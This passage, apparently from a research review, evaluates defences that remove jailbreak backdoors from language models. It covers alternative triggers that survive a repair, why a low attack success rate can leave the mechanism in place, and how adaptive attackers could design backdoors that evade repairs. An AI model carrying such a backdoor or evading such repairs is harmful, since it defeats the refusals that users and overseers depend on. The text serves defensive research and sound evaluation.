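| Pattern made for each picture | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Nearly all of these repairs would look complete if tested only with the original trigger. The group also fine-tuned models on correctly labeled pictures containing the known trigger, the image equivalent of adding the trigger to prompts with ordinary answers. This usually reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, but alternative triggers often still worked.

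It is less certain that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes can also fool image classifiers that never had a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues do not report how often the same search succeeds on such models. A standard search that ignored $d$ also succeeded on at least 97% of pictures for three of the four backdoors in ResNet-18 before any defence. In one place, the group defines the "backdoor region" as all features that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. By that definition, every successful change enters the region, even one that makes the picture resemble an ordinary member of the class.

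### Why a low ASR can leave the mechanism in place

The logical point holds even if these experiments do not fully establish it. Suppose a trigger produces an internal signal, and a language model stops refusing when the signal exceeds 2. The original trigger produces a signal of 3, and another phrase happens to produce 2.5. A repair could make the model ignore the original trigger or stop the signal from affecting refusal.

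| Model | Signal, original trigger | Signal, other phrase | Signal needed to stop refusal | ASR, original trigger | ASR, other phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the original trigger | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Signal no longer affects refusal | 3 | 2.5 | None is enough | 0% | 0% |

Both repairs have an attack success rate of zero on the original trigger, so telling them apart requires testing other triggers or producing the signal directly.

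Backdoored language models can respond to triggers that differ from the original. In the DeCNIP study, fragments of a trigger activated some backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found working triggers that only partly matched the true ones. The risk that a repair misses such triggers seems greatest for methods that train on one known or recovered trigger, such as Patcher. BEEAR and DeCNIP do not use the attacker's trigger during the repair, so their tests on that trigger already show some ability to generalise.

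A defender who knows the trigger could test more directly whether the model's response to the backdoor signal survived the repair. They would measure the drift the trigger causes in the hidden states before the repair, then add that drift to the repaired model's hidden states on harmful prompts without the trigger. If the model complies, the response may have survived. The test needs a model without a backdoor for comparison, because steering can stop any chat model from refusing. It can also miss a mechanism that uses a different direction after the repair.

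Kim and colleagues made a related measurement at layer 30 of a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, where the trigger shifted the hidden states by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After NEEDLE, triggered and clean prompts had the same position along that direction. But NEEDLE is designed to stop the edited layers from writing along it, so this mainly confirms that the edit worked as intended. The drop in ASR is better evidence that the direction mattered to the backdoor.

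### What a fair adaptive test requires

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the repair works and designs the backdoor to survive it. The test has to challenge the assumption the repair depends on, such as a uniform drift for BEEAR or an abrupt change between layers for CROW. Changing the trigger's wording or position is not enough if the repair never relied on either. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to evade repairs based on internal representations.

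The test should give the attacker every power that the paper's threat model allows. If the defender is repairing a checkpoint from an unknown source, the attacker must be able to control the whole training process. If the threat model only lets the attacker poison data, the test can keep to that limit, but its results are then weak evidence about downloaded models. Before the repair, the backdoor must work when the trigger is present, and the model must still refuse harmful requests without the trigger. Otherwise, a low ASR after the repair may only mean that the attack was weak.

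Since a real defender often cannot measure the attack success rate, researchers should choose a repair's settings on one group of backdoored models and test them unchanged on another group with different triggers and attack methods. Competing repairs should get the same information and a similar amount of tuning. If one method needs to know the trigger and another does not, separate comparisons for known and unknown triggers would be clearer than a single ranking.

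An average over attacks is a poor summary of such a test, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. CROW's average of 5.00% on Gemma includes one backdoor that still worked on 24.5% of prompts. A defence paper should report results for every attack, on several separately trained models and with all four kinds of prompt. Publishing the backdoored models and the repair code would let other groups look for attacks that the developers missed.

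If an attack defeats a repair at its usual settings, testers should also try stronger settings, which may still remove the backdoor. They should then measure how much usefulness and ordinary refusal the model loses, since a repair that works only by ruining the model has failed.

### Model size, adapters and later fine-tuning

BackdoorLLM planted jailbreak backdoors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with attack success rates of 81% to 86%, but tested defences only on the 7-billion-parameter version. BEEAR also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. DeCNIP and Patcher have results on larger models, but BD-VAX left more of the backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model than in a smaller one, which is a reason not to assume that repairs work as well on larger models.

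Most of the later tests also used backdoors planted through low-rank adapters. In the main NEEDLE experiments, the adapters had a rank of 8, so the attacker could change each matrix's output along at most eight directions, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have. The fine-tuning repairs in those experiments continued to train the attacker's own adapter, which a defender may not be able to do if the attacker has merged it into the model's weights.

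Kim and colleagues found that NEEDLE works on two fully fine-tuned models and a larger Gemma model, where harmful responses to clean prompts rose by at most about 2.5 percentage points. All three models had the easily removed insult backdoor with the same trigger, and the group did not run the other repairs on them. The three models were also trained on 1,500 extra examples of ordinary answers and safe refusals, which the main insult models lacked. The smaller side effects may therefore come from this data rather than the model's size or the type of fine-tuning.

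The repair may not last if the model is fine-tuned again. People often do this to adapt a downloaded model to their own task, and it could undo a small edit to the weights or restore a link that the repair had only weakened. Kim and colleagues leave this for future work, along with whether a model can relearn a backdoor after NEEDLE has removed it.

To test this, researchers could fine-tune the repaired model and a model that never had a backdoor on the same benign data, then measure compliance with and without the trigger at several points. If a gap between triggered and clean prompts appeared only in the repaired model, that would show the repair had not removed the whole backdoor. They could also fine-tune both models on a few poisoned examples. If the repaired model learned the backdoor faster, that would suggest part of the old mechanism had survived, even if the model's ASR had been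 zero immediately after the repair.
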